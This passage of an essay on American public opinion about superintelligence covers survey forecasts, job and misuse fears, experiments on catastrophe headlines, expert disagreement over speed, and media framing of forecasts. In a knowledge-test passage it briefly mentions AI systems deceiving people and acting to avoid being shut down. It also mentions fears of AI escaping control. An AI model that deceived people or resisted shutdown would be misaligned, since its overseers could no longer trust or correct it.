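| 2023 | Superintelligence, with no definition supplied | 2028 | 5 |
| 2025 | Superhuman AI | About 2030 | 5 |

AI researchers were surveyed two years before the first of these polls. Their combined forecast, calculated using GovAI's method, was 2061, 35 years later than the public's.

The surveys used different terms and methods, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Still, expecting AI soon does not seem to be enough to cause alarm. Americans already expected it soon in 2018, but concern grew sharply after 2021, while the expected arrival moved only a few years closer. Perhaps people who had given a near date without much thought began to take it seriously after using ChatGPT. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. These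 people may be reacting to progress that has already surprised them, and may have no particular view about whether a sudden leap is coming.

### Jobs and misuse

Several common fears about AI don't require superintelligence. Gallup found in 2026 that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Among adults under 30 the share rose from 62 to 75 per cent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose greatest worry is self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He could lose his livelihood even if those trucks were introduced over fifteen years, with ample notice.

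When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will use AI may have no opinion about how suddenly smarter-than-human AI would arrive. A separate CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans also worry about AI acting on its own to harm people.

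Psychologists who study "AI anxiety" treat it as several feelings. A widely used questionnaire by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang has separate scales for anxiety about learning to use AI, losing a job to it, AI being misused or getting out of control, and humanlike machines. None of the scales measures whether a person expects change to come abruptly, and a high total score could come from dread of learning new software.

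Asking people to rate AI's dangers one at a time is a poor way to learn which ones worry them most. When Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate six reasons not to develop superhuman AI, including extinction, loss of control and the concentration of power, between 61 and 66 per cent called each one a good reason. Such similar scores suggest that many people have a general opinion of AI and apply it to whatever danger the pollster mentions.

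### What do warnings of catastrophe do to people?

Polls measure people's beliefs, but to find out what caused those beliefs, researchers need to show different messages to randomly chosen groups. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits.

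Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms, and found no sign that it does. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout.

So warnings do raise concern, and the complaint about distraction looks wrong for individual readers. It could still be right about legislators or newspapers, which have limited time and space in a way that survey respondents do not. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. Someone who has followed alarming news for three years may react more strongly, or may have stopped reacting. The headlines also differed in how bad an outcome they described. To isolate the effect of suddenness, researchers would have to keep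 the outcome the same and vary only how fast it came.

Survey answers offer weaker evidence that information causes worry. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79 per cent of the respondents who scored highest on a test of what AI can do thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored lowest. But the test gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to believe alarming things about AI would have got those answers right, so the test partly measured worry. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46 per cent, supported unrestricted development.

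### Waiting for something with no date

There are good reasons to think suddenness would make a danger more frightening, although the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with small electric shocks. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), Archy de Berker and colleagues had 45 volunteers guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and gave them a painful shock whenever there was one. Volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50 per cent, and less stressed when a shock was certain.

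Unpredictable timing also has an effect. Christian Grillon and colleagues reported in 2004 that people waiting for shocks that could come at any moment startled more at a loud noise than people who always got a signal first. The usual explanation is that people who get a reliable signal can relax when it's absent, because they know they are safe.

Applying this to superintelligence is an inference. If AI improved slowly, with an agreed sign that the dangerous stage was near, people could put off worrying until they saw it. People who believe that AI could go from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks, and that nobody will see it coming, have no such time when they can feel safe. They also have no particular date to prepare for, because current forecasts put substantial probability on many different years.

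A sudden arrival might also frighten people because it would take away the chance to correct mistakes. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shock experiments, but nobody has measured how much the thought frightens the public.

Expecting a sudden arrival could also make people less anxious. A volunteer in a laboratory knows that the shock is seconds away and can't ignore it. Superintelligence has no fixed date and the prospect of it doesn't change daily life, so people may find it easy to put out of mind. The voters who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher seem to have done this. A slow decline in the number of jobs, which people can see among their neighbours, may cause more daily anxiety than a possible catastrophe with no visible signs.

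### How much do experts disagree about speed?

People who argue about AI in public explain their reasons at length, so researchers can check how often speed divides them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each one as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

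They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about extinction and similar risks. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
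|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts make up about a tenth of what these speakers say and 25.7 per cent of the roots of their disagreements. Not all of these forecasts are about speed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant able to block manipulation by other AIs. Disputes over forecasts of speed must therefore account for less than 25.7 per cent. But some disputes over cause and effect also involve speed, such as whether technology is outrunning human oversight, so the total share involving speed could be higher or lower than that figure.

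Speed matters a great deal in the disagreements between some pairs of speakers. Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One root of the two men's disagreement is whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements follow from it. They also disagree about whether the world could recover from a catastrophic failure, and settling the question of speed would not resolve that.

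Forecasts matter even more in the argument about jobs, where they account for 47.8 per cent of root disagreements. The two sides mostly argue about whether new work will replace old work as it has before.

These results come from guests on one podcast, many of them technologists, so they are weak evidence about why a truck driver or a teacher is worried. Language models also did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but deciding which disagreement lies at the root of another takes more judgement. The finding that values play a small part is more secure, because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached the same conclusion.

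### From a forecast to a headline

Few people read forecasts in their original form. On 19 November 2026 the news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This was a fair summary of what some experts thought possible, but "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range, without a probability. The same words would fit a forecaster who gave 2027 a 5 per cent chance and one who gave it 60 per cent.

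Changes to a forecast are even easier to misreport. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that news outlets had compared its old most likely year for superintelligence with its new median and reported the difference as a delay. The team's medians were already later than its most likely year when *AI 2027* came out, so that comparison would show a delay even if the team had changed nothing.

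In December 2025 the team did move its dates later, so the stories were right about the direction of the change but exaggerated its size. Within months the team moved the dates earlier again. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that the forecasters were guessing.

Forecasters are partly to blame. The AI Futures Project put the year it considered most likely in the title of its scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result it had wrongly presented as a probability.

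Journalists also often contrast company leaders with experts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Such contrasts are useful because company leaders have products to sell, but they can make an average look like a settled conclusion. Readers told only that experts "disagree" won't learn that experts whose middle estimate is 2040 may still see a real chance of arrival in 2028.

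### Does the alarm do any good?

People who want stricter controls on AI think public alarm is overdue. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules to prevent grave harm. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported his call alongside the poll. Politicians seldom act on dangers voters have never heard of, and by that autumn 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

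In October 2025, the same month it published the Bryson Gillette survey, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

A ban on smarter-than-human AI seems popular, but support for it depends on the alternatives offered. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 63 per cent of US adults backed such a ban. In the Bryson Gillette survey, which let respondents support several policies at once, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. When Quinnipiac made people choose the option closest to their view, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate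 its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Campaigners can fairly say that the public wants more caution, but they have much less evidence that it would choose a ban over a slowdown.

The 2023 result also shows that support for a ban came before the alarming events of 2026. Warnings may have done more to persuade politicians that the public was cautious than to make the public cautious.

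Critics reply that alarm is good advertising, since a company that says its product could end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Landymore described the Politico poll as a sign that Americans were accepting AI leaders' own claims. If the aim was to win the public over, it has failed, since 74 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The suspicion isn't absurd, because investors may be more impressed than voters. But a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to encourage demand for rules that could delay its products.

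Warnings could plausibly cause distress, but this has been poorly tested. The figures above don't show how many of the people who told a telephone poll they were "very concerned" are losing sleep. Even an honest forecast can upset people who do suffer, so the case against alarm would have to rest on warnings that overstate the danger or leave people with nothing useful to do, and a headline that gives a year with no probability does both.

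Forecasters may lose credibility when their dates pass. In 2018 the public gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, and Amodei's window has about a year left. So far there is little sign that missed dates have made Americans complacent, perhaps because AI has kept surprising them in other ways. That could change if 2027 ends without a superintelligence, after the headlines of November 2026. A forecaster who had given a 40 per cent chance would not have been wrong, but readers who remembered only the year would think the forecast had failed.

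Alarm may also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely moved among conservatives, at 44. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain the difference. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts of identity that evidence can no longer narrow. That has not happened yet on policy. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.
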